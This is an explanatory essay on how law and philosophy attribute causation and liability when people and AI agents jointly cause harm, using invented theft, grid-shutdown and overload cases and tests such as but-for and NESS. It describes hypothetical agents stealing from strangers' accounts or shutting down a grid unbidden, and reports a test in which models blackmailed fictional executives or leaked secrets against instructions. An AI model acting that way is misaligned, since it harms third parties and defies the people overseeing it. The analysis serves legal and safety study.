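# Attributing harm caused jointly by people and AI systems

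## When a harm needs both a person and an AI system

Attributing a harm means working out what caused it and who should answer for it. This is harder when an AI system is involved, because the system can behave in ways that no person chose. Developers train modern systems on data instead of specifying their behavior line by line, and can only partly predict their outputs. An AI agent, which can take actions such as sending email or moving money, also plans its own steps toward a goal that a person gives it. When those steps hurt someone, the harm may have needed both the person's decision and the system's behavior.

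In 2018, a self-driving Uber vehicle with a safety driver on board killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, use the case to illustrate how liability can fall on the nearest human. They write that the safety driver was certainly negligent, but that she alone carried criminal liability despite well-documented engineering failures. Prosecutors did not charge the company's self-driving unit, and the driver pleaded guilty.

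The four cases here are invented because real accidents involve disputed facts. They cover the main patterns in which people and AI systems cause harm together.

### Four cases

In the theft case, a user tells an AI agent to make money. Nobody mentions stealing, but the agent takes the money from strangers' bank accounts. Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave volunteers nearly the same story in a series of experiments, reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. A truth table lists every combination of contributions and its outcome.

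| User tells the agent to make money | Agent steals if told to make money | Strangers lose money |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes |
| yes | no | no |
| no | yes | no |
| no | no | no |

The loss occurs only in the top row, which describes what happened. As a formula, L = U ∧ A, meaning that the loss (L) occurs exactly when the user gives the instruction (U) *and* the agent has the tendency (A). The middle column records a tendency because the theft cannot occur without an instruction. In the third row, therefore, the agent has the same bad tendency but nobody gives the instruction.

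In the double-shutdown case, an attacker sends an AI agent to shut down a power grid. At the same moment, a second agent, which the grid's operator uses for maintenance, shuts it down on its own, although nobody at the operator wanted that. Either command alone would have shut down the grid.

| Attacker's agent shuts the grid down | Maintenance agent shuts the grid down | Blackout |
|---|---|---|
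| yes | yes | yes |
| yes | no | yes |
| no | yes | yes |
| no | no | no |

The formula is now B = X ∨ Y, where ∨ means "or". If either agent had not acted, the lights would still have gone out, so each agent's side can point to the other and claim to have made no difference. This is called overdetermination, meaning that more causes were at work than the harm needed. In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) discusses a human version with the same table, in which two snipers' bullets pierce a victim's heart at the same moment. Neither sniper could have prevented the death, and Beckers considers it obvious that both are responsible.

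In the earlier-shutdown case, the maintenance agent shuts down the grid at two o'clock, an hour before the attacker's agent was going to do so. Either shutdown would have lasted all afternoon.

| Attacker's agent ready to act at 3:00 | Maintenance agent acts at 2:00 | Grid dark at 2:30 | Grid dark at 3:30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | no | no | yes |
| no | yes | yes | yes |
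| no | no | no | no |

The last column matches the double-shutdown table entry for entry, but the events differ because the attacker's agent never touched a working grid. Lawyers and philosophers call this preemption: one cause brings about the harm before another, which would also have done so, can take effect. A table that lists only the acts and the final outcome omits the steps in between, which are all that distinguish the two cases. Beckers makes a related criticism of Braham and van Hees's earlier formal theory, that it links actions to the outcome through a single equation and so cannot represent indirect causes.

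In the seven-of-ten case, ten customers share a computing system, and each runs an AI agent on it. All ten agents add one unit of load each, without instructions to do so, and the system fails at seven units. A table of every combination of agents adding or not adding load would need 1,024 rows, but whether the system fails depends only on how many agents add load.

| Agents that add load | Combinations | System fails |
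|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 848 | no |
| 7 | 120 | yes |
| 8 | 45 | yes |
| 9 | 10 | yes |
| 10 (what happened) | 1 | yes |

No single agent could have crashed the system alone, and the system would have survived only if at least four of them had held back.

Courts dealt with all of these patterns long before AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* groups Anglo-American decisions in criminal law and tort (the law of civil wrongs) in much the same way. When a harm required several acts together, each wrongdoer is commonly liable for all of it. When either of two culpable acts would have been enough alone, both actors are liable. If only one of the two causes was a culpable act, that actor is almost always liable, even if the other cause was a natural event such as an avalanche. Courts also impose liability when any two of three acts would have been enough, which is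 a smaller version of the seven-of-ten case. In preemption cases, only the actor whose act took effect before the other could is liable for the harm.

Those results hold for acts, but for omissions (failures to prevent a harm), the entry reports that courts mostly hold nobody liable when each of several omissions would have been enough on its own. This difference could matter a good deal for AI, since a complaint against a developer may well be that it left out a safeguard.

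### The parties, and the one nobody can sue

The usual parties are the developer, which builds and trains the model; the deployer, which uses it in a product or in its own business; the user, who gives it instructions; the victim; and the AI system. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that proposes law reform in England and Wales, adds other firms in the supply chain: those that supply data, those that build a model into other software, and those that package and sell the result. One organization can hold several roles. The grid operator in the shutdown cases, for example, deployed the maintenance agent and is among the victims of the blackout.

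Unlike the other parties, an AI system has no legal personality, the status that allows a company to own property or face a lawsuit, so according to the Law Commission it can be neither sued nor prosecuted. Porter and colleagues report that no legal system treats AI systems as legal persons. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce restated the position for English law in July 2026 in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement on harms that nobody caused deliberately. Employers are often liable for wrongs that their employees commit, which lawyers call vicarious liability. According to SCL's summary, *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the taskforce rejects extending this liability to the owners of AI agents, because an AI system cannot owe a duty and so commits no wrong for which its owner could be vicariously liable. An employer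 may still be liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly.

Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have passed laws denying AI legal personhood, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). That article lists a Tennessee bill as pending, but *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts Tennessee among the states that have passed such laws. In Kentucky, state representative Adrielle Camuel is proposing a similar bill that would also confirm that nobody can use AI as a shield from criminal liability, according to *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026).

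A victim therefore has to find a liable person or company behind the system, and may not find one. The Law Commission calls this a liability gap, where an AI system causes harm and no natural or legal person is liable for it. It does not treat every gap as a defect, because many harms that people do to one another also leave no one liable.

Negligence, or liability for carelessness, is one of the two most relevant routes to compensation. Porter and colleagues list four elements: the defendant owed the victim a duty of care, the defendant breached it by falling below the standard of a reasonable person, the breach caused the harm, and the harm lay within the scope of the duty. It can be hard to establish all four. The Law Commission gives the example of a healthcare provider that uses an AI diagnostic system on its patients. The provider probably owes them a duty, but if it used the system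 as intended and acted reasonably, it has not breached that duty. The fault may lie with a firm further up the supply chain, perhaps the one that prepared the training data, but it is unclear whether that firm owed the patients a duty.

According to Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI*, English product liability is strict, so a manufacturer is liable for death, personal injury or damage to private property caused by its defective product even if it was not at fault. The Law Commission says one aim is to place responsibility on those in the supply chain who are best able to reduce the harm and insure against it. SCL reports that the UK taskforce reads the current regime as covering AI only when it is part of a tangible product, which excludes most standalone software. On that reading, the rule covers a defective household robot but not the agent in the theft case. The strangers would probably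 have a second problem, because money missing from an account is hard to describe as damage to property.

### Five questions in one

In the theft case, "Who caused it?" can mean at least five questions, which may have different answers.

The question can be about factual cause, meaning what contributed to the harm, before any question of blame. Lawyers usually start with the but-for test, under which an act is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. When there were more causes than the harm required, some prefer the NESS test, under which an act is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions sufficient for the harm. Porter and colleagues, who separate causal responsibility from responsibilities that come with a role, legal liability and moral responsibility, require only that an actor was *a* cause, not the only or most important one. By that standard,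 the user and the agent both caused the theft, and the developer very likely did too. Causation is necessary for liability and moral responsibility but not sufficient for either. People forget this often enough that, as Porter and colleagues note, NHS England has advised those who investigate patient safety incidents to avoid the word "cause".

A court also has to decide how far down the chain of consequences a wrongdoer is legally responsible, a limit called proximate cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example is a man who stabs a woman, who then refuses medical treatment on religious grounds, knowing she will die without it. The stabbing is plainly a factual cause of her death, but it is a legal cause only if it is also a proximate cause. In the theft case, the Law Commission's account suggests the user could argue that theft was not a reasonably foreseeable result of the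 instruction, or that the agent's unexpected conduct was an intervening cause that broke the chain of causation.

For Porter and colleagues, people are morally responsible for an outcome if they were a cause of it, could have chosen not to be, and could reasonably have foreseen it. Others may hold them to account only if they also fell short of a moral duty or standard of care. Someone who asks software to make money, with no reason to expect a crime, may therefore not be to blame. Philosophers differ on whether the AI agent could be blameworthy. Porter and colleagues say it could not, because AI systems cannot choose not to act as they do. Beckers wants a definition of responsibility that can apply to AI systems, and treats any action that results from the correct operation of a system's program as under the system's control. This is a much weaker idea of control, and it supports a weaker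 kind of responsibility, which comes before blame and does not amount to it.

Most criminal offenses require a state of mind such as intent or knowledge, and the Law Commission points out that only a person's state of mind counts, whatever was going on inside the AI system. The user did not mean to steal and the agent cannot stand trial, so there may be a theft in the everyday sense but nobody a prosecutor could convict of it.

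Suppose instead that a civil court finds both the user and the developer liable. Dividing liability for one harm among several parties is called apportionment. Under joint and several liability, the common arrangement in Anglo-American tort law, each wrongdoer is liable for the full amount, so the victims can collect everything from whichever party has money. The wrongdoers may then argue over shares between themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts weigh the strength of each party's causal connection to the harm alongside its degree of fault. An AI system is hard to include in this division because it cannot pay a share. If a court attributed half of the theft to the agent's behavior, the user, the developer or the victims would have to bear that half.

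The last question is which risk source an event should count under. It matters more to people who study large-scale risk than to courts, because the answer affects where to put precautions. Misuse is harm that a person using the AI system intends. Misalignment is an AI system pursuing ends, or choosing means, that the people responsible for it did not want. The Law Commission describes a test that illustrates misalignment, in which a developer gave 16 advanced models access to email and sensitive information at a fictitious company. Some of them blackmailed fictional executives or leaked secrets even when expressly told not to. Accident usually means harm that nobody intended and that came from error or bad luck.

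The theft case counts as misalignment because the user wanted money but did not want it stolen. If the user had told the agent to hack bank accounts, the same losses to the same strangers would have counted as misuse. The seven-of-ten case could count as an accident or as ten small misalignments, depending on whether the customers would have objected to adding one unit of load.

The shutdown cases are harder to classify. The double shutdown was a complete case of misuse and also a complete case of misalignment. Counting it under both headings overstates the number of blackouts, but counting it under only one leaves out a danger that was enough to cause the blackout by itself. The earlier shutdown counts only as misalignment if it is classified by factual cause. A grid operator who planned from that record would fix the maintenance agent but do nothing about an attacker who was an hour from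 succeeding.

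## The but-for test and the choice of comparison

The Restatement, a summary of American tort law that many courts rely on, defines factual cause by the but-for test (Robertson, 2009, *Causation in the Restatement (Third) of Torts*). In a civil case, the victim normally has to show that the harm would probably not have happened without the defendant's conduct, and courts often take "probably" to mean a chance above 50%. The test is widely used across jurisdictions (Kim, 2023, *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*), and Wagner (2024), in *Causal AI*, calls it "remarkably persistent" after decades of criticism.

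Some American courts used a looser test, which counted anything that was a "substantial factor" in the harm as a cause. Wright (2001), in *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, quoted the torts scholar Dan Dobbs, who called it "not so much a test as an incantation", and hoped courts would abandon it. The newest Restatement dropped the test. According to Garmisa (2021), the highest court in Massachusetts followed in 2021 and made but-for the standard in most cases, including those with several alleged causes.

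In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a death with several possible causes. Joshua Banka died in 2010 after a binge in which he smoked marijuana and injected stolen oxycodone, then heroin that Marcus Burrage had sold him. Federal law sets a minimum sentence of 20 years when death "results from" a drug that the defendant distributed. Two experts testified that the heroin contributed to the death, but neither could say whether Banka would have lived without it. One said that Banka's death would have been "very less likely". The trial judge told the jury that a contributing cause was enough, and Burrage received a 20-year sentence.

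All nine justices voted to reverse, according to SCOTUSblog's *Burrage v. United States*. The Court held that "results from," in its ordinary sense, requires a but-for cause. Prosecutors had argued that this would make overdose cases too hard to prove, since at least 46% of overdose deaths in 2010 involved more than one drug. The Court replied that Congress could have written "contributes to" but did not, and that the government could not specify how large a contribution had to be. A but-for cause can still be small. Poison that kills a man already weakened by disease is a but-for cause of his death if he would have lived without it.

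*Burrage* interprets one federal statute, and some states accept less than but-for causation. But a prosecutor using a similarly worded law would have the same difficulty if they could prove only that an AI system contributed to a death.

### Everybody passes in the theft case

In the theft case, L = U ∧ A, so the user's instruction and the agent's tendency to steal both pass the test. The developer's work also passes, because without it there would have been no agent to instruct.

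This does not help a court decide which of the three matters most, because every condition in an "and" formula is equally necessary. The U.S. Supreme Court illustrated this with a baseball game that the visitors win 1–0 after their first batter hits a home run. The win resulted from the home run, but also from good pitching, the coach's decision to put that batter in the lineup and the league's decision to schedule the game. In the theft case, the bank's decision to offer online accounts probably passes the but-for test as well.

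*Mitchell v. Gonzales*, a California case that Wright discusses, concerned a child who drowned. The defense lawyer argued that the claim failed if the child's inability to swim was a but-for cause. The inability to swim was a but-for cause, but so was the defendants' negligence. The same confusion could arise in AI cases if the developer points to the user's instruction and the user points to the agent. Both would be right about those causes, but that would not show that their own conduct was not also a cause.

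### Compared with what?

"Without the conduct" doesn't fully describe the alternative, because something else would have happened instead. *Loss Counterfactuals* (Teng, 2026) gives the example of a person who carelessly destroys someone's bicycle. If the owner would otherwise still have the bicycle, he has lost a bicycle, but if somebody else would have innocently destroyed it later that day, he is no worse off.

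The legal scholar Glanville Williams wanted courts to subtract the wrongful act and put nothing in its place. Teng thinks this is impossible. A person who does not take the train to London must be doing something else, and taking away a driver's speeding leaves a driver going more slowly. Schaffer (2011), in *Contrastive Causation in the Law*, argues that the law determines the replacement, which is the situation in which the defendant acted lawfully. If so, what counts as a cause in fact is partly a legal question, as Broadbent (2009) holds in *Fact and Law in the Causal Inquiry*.

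The replacement is fairly obvious with a speeding driver, but there are several plausible ones with an AI system. In the theft case, for example, the developer released the agent with no check on transfers out of other people's accounts. Suppose also that the user could not have broken into a bank account himself, would have refused if the agent had asked permission to break into one, and had been choosing between this agent and a rival product that steals when given the same instruction.

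| What replaces the release | What happens then | Is the release a but-for cause? |
|---|---|---|
| No AI system at all | The user makes no money and steals none | yes |
| The same agent, with a reasonable safeguard | The agent asks for permission and the user refuses | yes |
| Another available agent of similar ability | The rival agent steals the money | no |
| A skilled human | A freelancer finds some paid work | yes |

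The facts of the theft are the same in every row, but the third answer differs. Other cases produce other patterns. Suppose an AI diagnostic system misses a tumor in a scan that nobody else would have read. When the comparison is with no AI, the system's error is not a but-for cause of the missed diagnosis, because the tumor would have gone unnoticed anyway. When the comparison is with a skilled radiologist, who might well have seen the tumor, the error is a cause if the radiologist would have seen it.

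The comparison in the third row would benefit a careless industry, because if every company sold agents that steal, each could say that the victims would have lost their money to a competitor's product. Teng describes cases in which courts leave other people's wrongs out of the comparison, so this defense might fail where the rival developer was careless too. He treats those cases as exceptions that need their own justification, because his general rule is to ask what really would have happened. Legislators can also choose the comparison in advance. For example, California's 2025 law on frontier AI excludes some information that is already public from its definition of catastrophic risk.

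### The case for comparing with careful conduct

In negligence cases, lawyers usually choose the comparison in the second row. In Robertson's four steps, the lawyer identifies the injury, identifies the careless conduct, imagines that conduct corrected just enough to make it careful, with nothing else changed, and asks whether the injury would probably have been avoided. For the developer, this means imagining the same agent, user and instruction, plus an adequate check on transfers.

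One argument for this is that comparing with absence makes the but-for test too easy to meet. A driver who keeps to the speed limit and hits a pedestrian who runs into the road is a but-for cause of the harm if the alternative is not driving. So is a developer who took every reasonable precaution, if the alternative is no AI system. The scholars Robert Keeton and Leon Green accepted this result and relied on a later question, whether the harm matched the risk that made the conduct wrongful. According to Wright, their approach can lead to absurd results and courts have clearly rejected it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a less settled practice, in which courts only "occasionally and inconsistently" excuse a defendant on the ground that the culpable aspect of the conduct made no difference.

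The structure of negligence provides another reason, since causation has to link the breach of duty to the harm. If the speeding made no difference to the harm, that link is missing. Product liability has a similar requirement. The victim has to connect the damage to the defect, so the natural comparison is the same product without the defect.

Comparing what happened with what would have happened under careful conduct can still help a careless defendant. Robertson mentions people who hurt themselves by misusing a product and sue because it carried no warning. They will probably lose if they admit they would not have read one. The same problem arises in the theft case if the user approves every request without looking. The missing check then makes no difference, because he would have approved the theft, and neither does his inattention, because the agent never asked him anything.

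An Alabama court faced this pattern in *Saunders System Birmingham Co. v. Adams* (1928). A company had rented out a car with no brakes, and the driver hit someone without pressing the brake pedal. The court cleared the company on reasoning that would have cleared the driver too. William Prosser, who wrote the standard American treatise on torts, thought the result badly wrong. He proposed holding the company and the driver each liable for destroying the victim's claim against the other, but hardly any judges have adopted the idea.

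If asking an agent to make money was not careless, the user's original instruction was not a breach, and the method has nothing to correct. The instruction is still a factual cause in the everyday sense when the comparison is with saying nothing. The agent owes no duty, so "careful conduct" has no legal meaning for it. The sensible comparison is with an agent that pursues the same goal without stealing.

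Robertson imagines a developer that is just careful enough to meet its duty. Teng would ask what the developer would in fact have done had it been careful, which may be more than its duty required. In the English case *Robbins v Bexley*, a council had neglected its poplar trees, but its past pruning had gone beyond what its duty required, which was evidence that it would have done so again. By the same reasoning, if a developer's earlier agents had always asked for approval before any transfer, a court could assume that the agent in question would have too, even if the law required less.

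The objection is that nobody can know what a defendant would have done in circumstances that never occurred. Teng replies that courts already decide disputed facts on incomplete evidence, such as what two people said in an unrecorded conversation, and that courts need only a probability. He seems right, but his reply depends on having some evidence, and a young company with a new kind of product may have no past practice to examine.

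### When the same instruction gives different results

Language models usually choose each fragment of text by a weighted random draw, so an agent given the same instruction twice may steal one time and not the other. The truth table for the theft case had a yes or a no under "agent steals if told to make money", but for a real agent the entry would often be a probability.

Suppose the agent has a risky setting that lets it act without approval. In tests it steals in 4 of 1,000 runs with the setting on and in 1 of 1,000 with it off. The relative risk, written RR, is the first rate divided by the second, which is 4. If one theft per 1,000 runs would have happened anyway, the setting accounts for the other three. So when the agent steals with the setting on, the probability that the setting caused the theft is 3/4, or 75%. In general:

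probability of causation = (risk with − risk without) / risk with = 1 − 1/RR

That meets the civil standard of more than 50%, but it would not be enough in a criminal case like *Burrage*, where the jury had to be sure beyond a reasonable doubt that the death resulted from the drug.

The formula gives exactly 50% when RR is 2, so many lawyers have treated a doubling of the risk as the line between winning and losing. According to Schachtman Law, a defense lawyer's blog, defense counsel in toxic-substance cases quickly took up a passage in the 1994 edition of the federal courts' manual on scientific evidence that seemed to endorse this threshold. The UK Supreme Court discussed a "doubles-the-risk" test in *Sienkiewicz v Greif* but did not have to decide on it. Laleng and Feeny (2021), in *Law and Epidemiological Evidence*, report that the judges disagreed about the test, and that lawyers still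 refer to it because the judges did not reject it.

The 75% depends on two assumptions. The first is that there is no confounding, meaning that nothing else explains the difference between the groups. Wagner gives the example of ice cream sales and crime, which rise together because of warm weather. If the figures came from ordinary customers, those who turn on the risky setting might also give their agents more aggressive goals, and the goals could explain some of the extra thefts.

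The usual remedy is a randomized trial, but researchers cannot ethically expose people to a suspected poison. They can run an agent thousands of times against fake bank accounts, changing only the setting. This is an advantage of AI cases over toxic-substance cases, provided that the fake accounts are enough like the real ones. Researchers also need enough runs to rule out chance. If the setting made no difference and only five thefts occurred, at least four of them would still occur under the suspect setting nearly one time in five.

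The second assumption is that the setting never prevents a theft. It might, for instance if an agent with more freedom sometimes finds honest work before it gets around to stealing. The same test results then fit a different story:

| Thefts per 1,000 runs | Setting prevents none | Setting prevents one |
|---|---|---|
| Happen with the setting on or off | 1 | 0 |
| Happen only with the setting on | 3 | 4 |
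| Happen only with the setting off | 0 | 1 |
| **Total with the setting on** | 4 | 4 |
| **Total with the setting off** | 1 | 1 |
| **Probability of causation** | 75% | 100% |

Without the second assumption, 75% is a minimum. This matters more when the ratio is low. With 4 thefts against 3, the formula gives 25%, but the true figure could be anything from 25% to 100%. A relative risk below 2 therefore does not show that the setting probably made no difference. Greenland (1999), in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, lists treating the two quantities as equal, without qualification, among the most common errors that scientific experts make in court, and adds that the error has entered judicial precedents. The formula also covers only one factor at a time, and when two factors interact, their separate percentages can add up to more than 100.

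Because the agent's behavior is partly random, the comparison has to keep the luck of the original run as well as the instruction, which the 75% figure in effect does. If the alternative were a completely fresh run, the setting would look almost certain to be the cause, because with it off the agent would avoid stealing in 999 of 1,000 runs. But with the setting still on, the agent would avoid stealing in 996 of 1,000. By the same reasoning, starting the agent a second later would also have prevented the theft, and the moment when the user pressed the button would be a cause of it.

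### Replaying a recorded run

Software can provide evidence that human decisions cannot, because someone can run it again. Kim writes that even the randomized methods in machine learning give the same output for exactly the same input. That input includes the version of the model, any hidden instructions, every web page the agent read, and the random numbers it drew, and differences in hardware can also change the output slightly. Kim wants developers to document how they trained a model and how it operated, and wants that information to be accessible. Nobody can attempt a replay without such records.

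If a replay reproduces the theft step for step, the record is probably complete enough to work with. An investigator can then change one thing, such as adding a transfer check, and run the replay again. Suppose the agent originally emptied the accounts at step 40, but with the check it stops there and asks for permission. This is good evidence that the check would have worked, and stronger than most of the evidence courts have when they reconstruct human choices.

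The problem starts at step 41, where the record does not contain the user's answer because nobody asked him the question. If he refuses, the agent will try something else, perhaps on a website it never visited in the original run, and the investigator has to guess or simulate what it would have found there. The recorded random numbers are still available, but they now apply to different choices. The investigator can only run many versions from that point and count how often the agent steals, so the result is again a percentage that depends on assumptions.

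Replaying the task also does not settle which comparison to use. The investigator could rerun it with the safeguard, with the rival's agent or with the setting off and get a different result each time, and a court would still need a reason to prefer one comparison over the others. The log does not show what the developer would have done if it had been more careful, either.

### Two sufficient causes and no answer

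Even with perfect records, the but-for test fails in the double-shutdown case. Since B = X ∨ Y, either command alone would have caused the blackout, so neither is a but-for cause.

Comparing with careful conduct does not help. A reasonable safeguard on the maintenance agent would have stopped its command, but the lights would still have gone out. The attacker, who sent an agent to cause a blackout, can make the same argument.

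In *Burrage*, the U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged that courts generally impose liability in cases like this. The Court's example was a victim whom one person fatally stabs while another, acting independently, shoots him in the head. The justices did not have to accept or reject that special rule, because no expert had said that the heroin alone would have killed Banka. Under the but-for test, neither agent's shutdown command caused the blackout, so lawyers who want to call either command a cause need a different test, such as NESS.

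## The NESS test for harms with more than enough causes

Under the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set", the attacker's command was a cause of the blackout in the double-shutdown case. Leaving aside the maintenance agent, the command, a working grid and a live network connection were together enough for a blackout, and they would not have been enough without the command.

### Hart and Honoré, Mackie and Wright

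Wright traces the test to a 1959 book by the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré. They drew on David Hume's view that nobody directly sees one event cause another, so people judge causes from what regularly follows what. John Stuart Mill had added that a result can have several sets of conditions that are each sufficient, even on a single occasion. This allows for two shutdowns that were each enough to cause the harm.

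In 1965, the philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed a closely related definition, in which a cause is an INUS condition. Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, spells this out as an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. The attacker's command meets this definition. It was insufficient alone, since it would have done nothing to a disconnected grid. It was a necessary part of a sufficient set, and that set was unnecessary because the maintenance agent supplied another one.

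Wright developed the test for tort law in 1985 and tightened the wording in 2001. Under the 2001 wording, a condition contributed to a result if and only if it belonged to a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result and would not have been sufficient without that condition. The last clause excludes irrelevant facts. If someone carelessly starts a fire while wearing a pink ribbon, the fire and the ribbon together are sufficient to burn down a house, but so is the fire without the ribbon.

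Wright also removed limits that Hart and Honoré had placed on the idea. They had apparently assumed that a cause must be either necessary for the harm or sufficient without the competing causes, which would leave no causes in the seven-of-ten case. They had also refused to apply the test when one person merely gave another a reason or opportunity to act. This second limit would matter a great deal for AI, because a user's instruction looks like a reason to act, and a developer who releases a capable agent provides an opportunity. Wright held that both can be causes in fact, and that whether either person should answer for the harm is a separate question.

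### Listing the sufficient sets

The double-shutdown case has three sufficient sets, if the background conditions, such as a working grid, are taken for granted.

| Sufficient set | Is the attacker's command necessary to it? | Is the maintenance agent's command necessary to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's command | yes | not in the set |
| Maintenance agent's command | not in the set | yes |
| Both commands | no | no |

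A command needs only one "yes" to count as a cause, so both commands are causes. The but-for test fails in the bottom row because it starts from everything that happened and removes one thing.

In the seven-of-ten case, any seven of the ten agents form a sufficient set, and there are 120 ways to choose seven. Every member of such a set is necessary to it, because six units of load do not crash the system. Sets of eight, nine or ten agents are sufficient too, but they have agents to spare and no member is necessary. Each agent belongs to 84 of the 120 sets of seven, so all ten agents are causes. (Engineers who study system failures call these smallest sufficient combinations minimal cut sets.)

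When only one sufficient set exists, as in the theft case, NESS and the but-for test give the same result, and NESS is no better for judging which cause matters more.

### Fires, mills and a bus

American courts have decided cases with the same structure. In *Corey v. Havener* (1902), two noisy motorcycles sped past a wagon, one on each side, and the horse bolted. In *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1927), two fires merged and destroyed the plaintiff's property, which either fire alone would have destroyed. Both courts treated the defendant's conduct as a cause.

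The Second Restatement, the 1965 edition of that summary of American tort law, had a rule for such cases, but it covered only two forces that were both "actively operating". Wright's counterexample is a chain built to hold 200 pounds. Bob lets a link rust until the chain can hold only 150. Carol, unaware of the rust, hangs 220 pounds on the chain, and it breaks at the rusty link. Her load would have broken even a sound chain, and the rusty link would have broken even under a load that a sound chain could carry. Because rust is passive, neither fault counts as a cause under the Restatement's rule, but both contributed under NESS.

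A missing safeguard in an AI system is a lot like the rusty link. NESS and court practice differ here because courts mostly hold nobody liable when each of several omissions would have been enough alone to cause the harm.

*Warren v. Parkhurst* (1904) is closer to the seven-of-ten case. Twenty-six mill owners each put a small amount of waste into a creek, and the combined stench made the plaintiff's land useless. No single discharge was necessary or sufficient for the harm. The court wrote, "No one defendant caused that injury. All of the defendants did cause it."

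The UK Supreme Court dealt with a similar pattern in *FCA v Arch* (2021), which concerned insurance for businesses that lost income during the Covid-19 pandemic. Some policies covered the effects of disease within a certain distance of the premises, but the government had imposed restrictions because of cases all over the country. Insurers argued that the restrictions would have been imposed even without the local cases. The court rejected this argument and treated each case of the disease as an equally effective cause of the restrictions. It gave the example of 20 people pushing a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough, which has the same structure as the seven-of-ten case. However, the decision interpreted insurance contracts, and an English court might not reason the same way about negligence.

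The NESS test is harder to apply when contributions are unequal. Halpern discusses an example of Wright's in which one company discharges 15 units of waste, another discharges 13, and 14 are enough to cause injury. The larger discharge is a but-for cause. Under NESS, the smaller one counts as a cause only if the first company could have discharged a smaller amount, such as 4 units, that would have caused injury only with the other 13. If the first company's equipment could discharge only 15 units or none, the smaller discharge is not a cause. The same question would arise if AI agents put unequal loads on a shared system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts always hold the large contributor liable in such cases but are inconsistent about small ones.

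### What "sufficient" means when one cause comes first

The earlier-shutdown case is harder for the NESS test. The maintenance agent cut the power at 2:00, and the attacker's agent was ready to cut it at 3:00. The but-for test is enough for the first hour, since the lights would have been on without the maintenance agent. The darkness at 3:30 is harder to attribute, because it would have happened even without that agent.

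An attacker's agent that is ready to shut down the grid at 3:00 seems sufficient for the grid to be dark at 3:30. If it is, the agent counts as a cause of the blackout under the NESS test, even though it played no part.

Halpern makes this objection with a poisoning. Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison works. The poison and the drinking look sufficient for death, and the poison is necessary to that set, so Claire is a cause under the NESS test. Wright had answered in 1985 that the set must also include Pamela being alive when the poison takes effect. Halpern doesn't see how that helps, because if Pamela drinks the poisoned tea, she dies whether or not she is still alive when the poison takes effect, so the shorter set is just as sufficient. He also asks where the list of extra conditions would stop, since some people may be immune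 to the poison and somebody might have given her an antidote.

Wright gave his fullest answer in 2001, before Halpern published this objection, in a response to the philosopher Richard Fumerton and the legal scholar Ken Kress. He counts a set of conditions as sufficient only if it completes a causal law, meaning that every condition the law lists, and the result, actually existed on that occasion. The law by which fire destroys houses requires the fire to reach a house that is still standing, so a second fire that arrives after the house has burned down does not complete it. Likewise, a shutdown command causes a blackout by reaching a live grid. The grid was already down at 3:00, so the attacker's agent could not complete that law.

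This gives the right result, but Halpern points out that Wright never defines "causal law" or says when one is relevant. His example is a patient who dies after taking a new drug. Whether the drug was part of a sufficient set depends on what the drug does, which is what is in dispute. The complaint seems fair, because a court can use Wright's test to organize knowledge about how a harm came about but has to get that knowledge elsewhere.

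### Beckers's repair

Beckers defines sufficiency with a causal model, which is a list of variables with an equation for each variable that is determined by others. For the earlier shutdown, let Y mean that the maintenance agent sends its command at 2:00 and X that the attacker's agent is ready at 3:00. H_Y means that the maintenance agent's command cut off a live grid, and H_X means that the command from the attacker's agent did. The symbol ¬ means "not".

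- H_Y = Y
- H_X = X ∧ ¬H_Y
- B = H_Y ∨ H_X

In the actual events, Y, X and H_Y are true and H_X is false. B, the darkness at 3:30, is true.

Beckers counts a set of facts as sufficient if fixing them guarantees the result whatever values the other variables take. By that standard, the attacker's readiness is not sufficient for the blackout (B), because the model allows a case in which neither command reaches a live grid. The maintenance agent's command is not sufficient by itself either. H_Y is sufficient for B, and Y is sufficient for H_Y, so there is a causal path from Y through H_Y to B, but no such path from X.

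Defining NESS as a chain of these links creates a different problem. Suppose the maintenance agent does nothing, which leaves the grid live, and the attacker's agent shuts it down at 3:00. A live grid and a ready attacker are jointly sufficient for the attacker's command to work, and that command is sufficient for the blackout. Every link holds, so the maintenance agent's inaction counts as a cause of the blackout under this definition.

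Beckers calls this kind of result absurd and adds a condition to form counterfactual NESS (CNESS). Under CNESS, an act is a cause only if some alternative to it would *not* have caused the same outcome along the same path or part of that path. The idle agent's inaction fails this condition because acting would have caused the blackout through H_Y alone, which is part of the longer path through H_Y and H_X. In the original case, the maintenance agent's command meets the condition because doing nothing would have led to the blackout only by the longer path.

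### The modified Halpern–Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl built a rival definition from the same kind of model and have since revised it. Beckers says that NESS was an inspiration for their definition and gives the modified version in three clauses.

- **AC1.** The candidate cause and the harm both happened.
- **AC2.** There is some group of other facts, possibly none, such that if those facts stay as they actually were and the candidate changes, the harm does not happen.
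- **AC3.** No smaller part of the candidate passes AC2 on its own.

The second clause is a but-for test in which an investigator may hold selected facts at their actual values while changing the candidate cause, but may not give those facts new values. The third clause removes unnecessary parts of the candidate cause, such as a sneeze that happened to accompany a dropped match.

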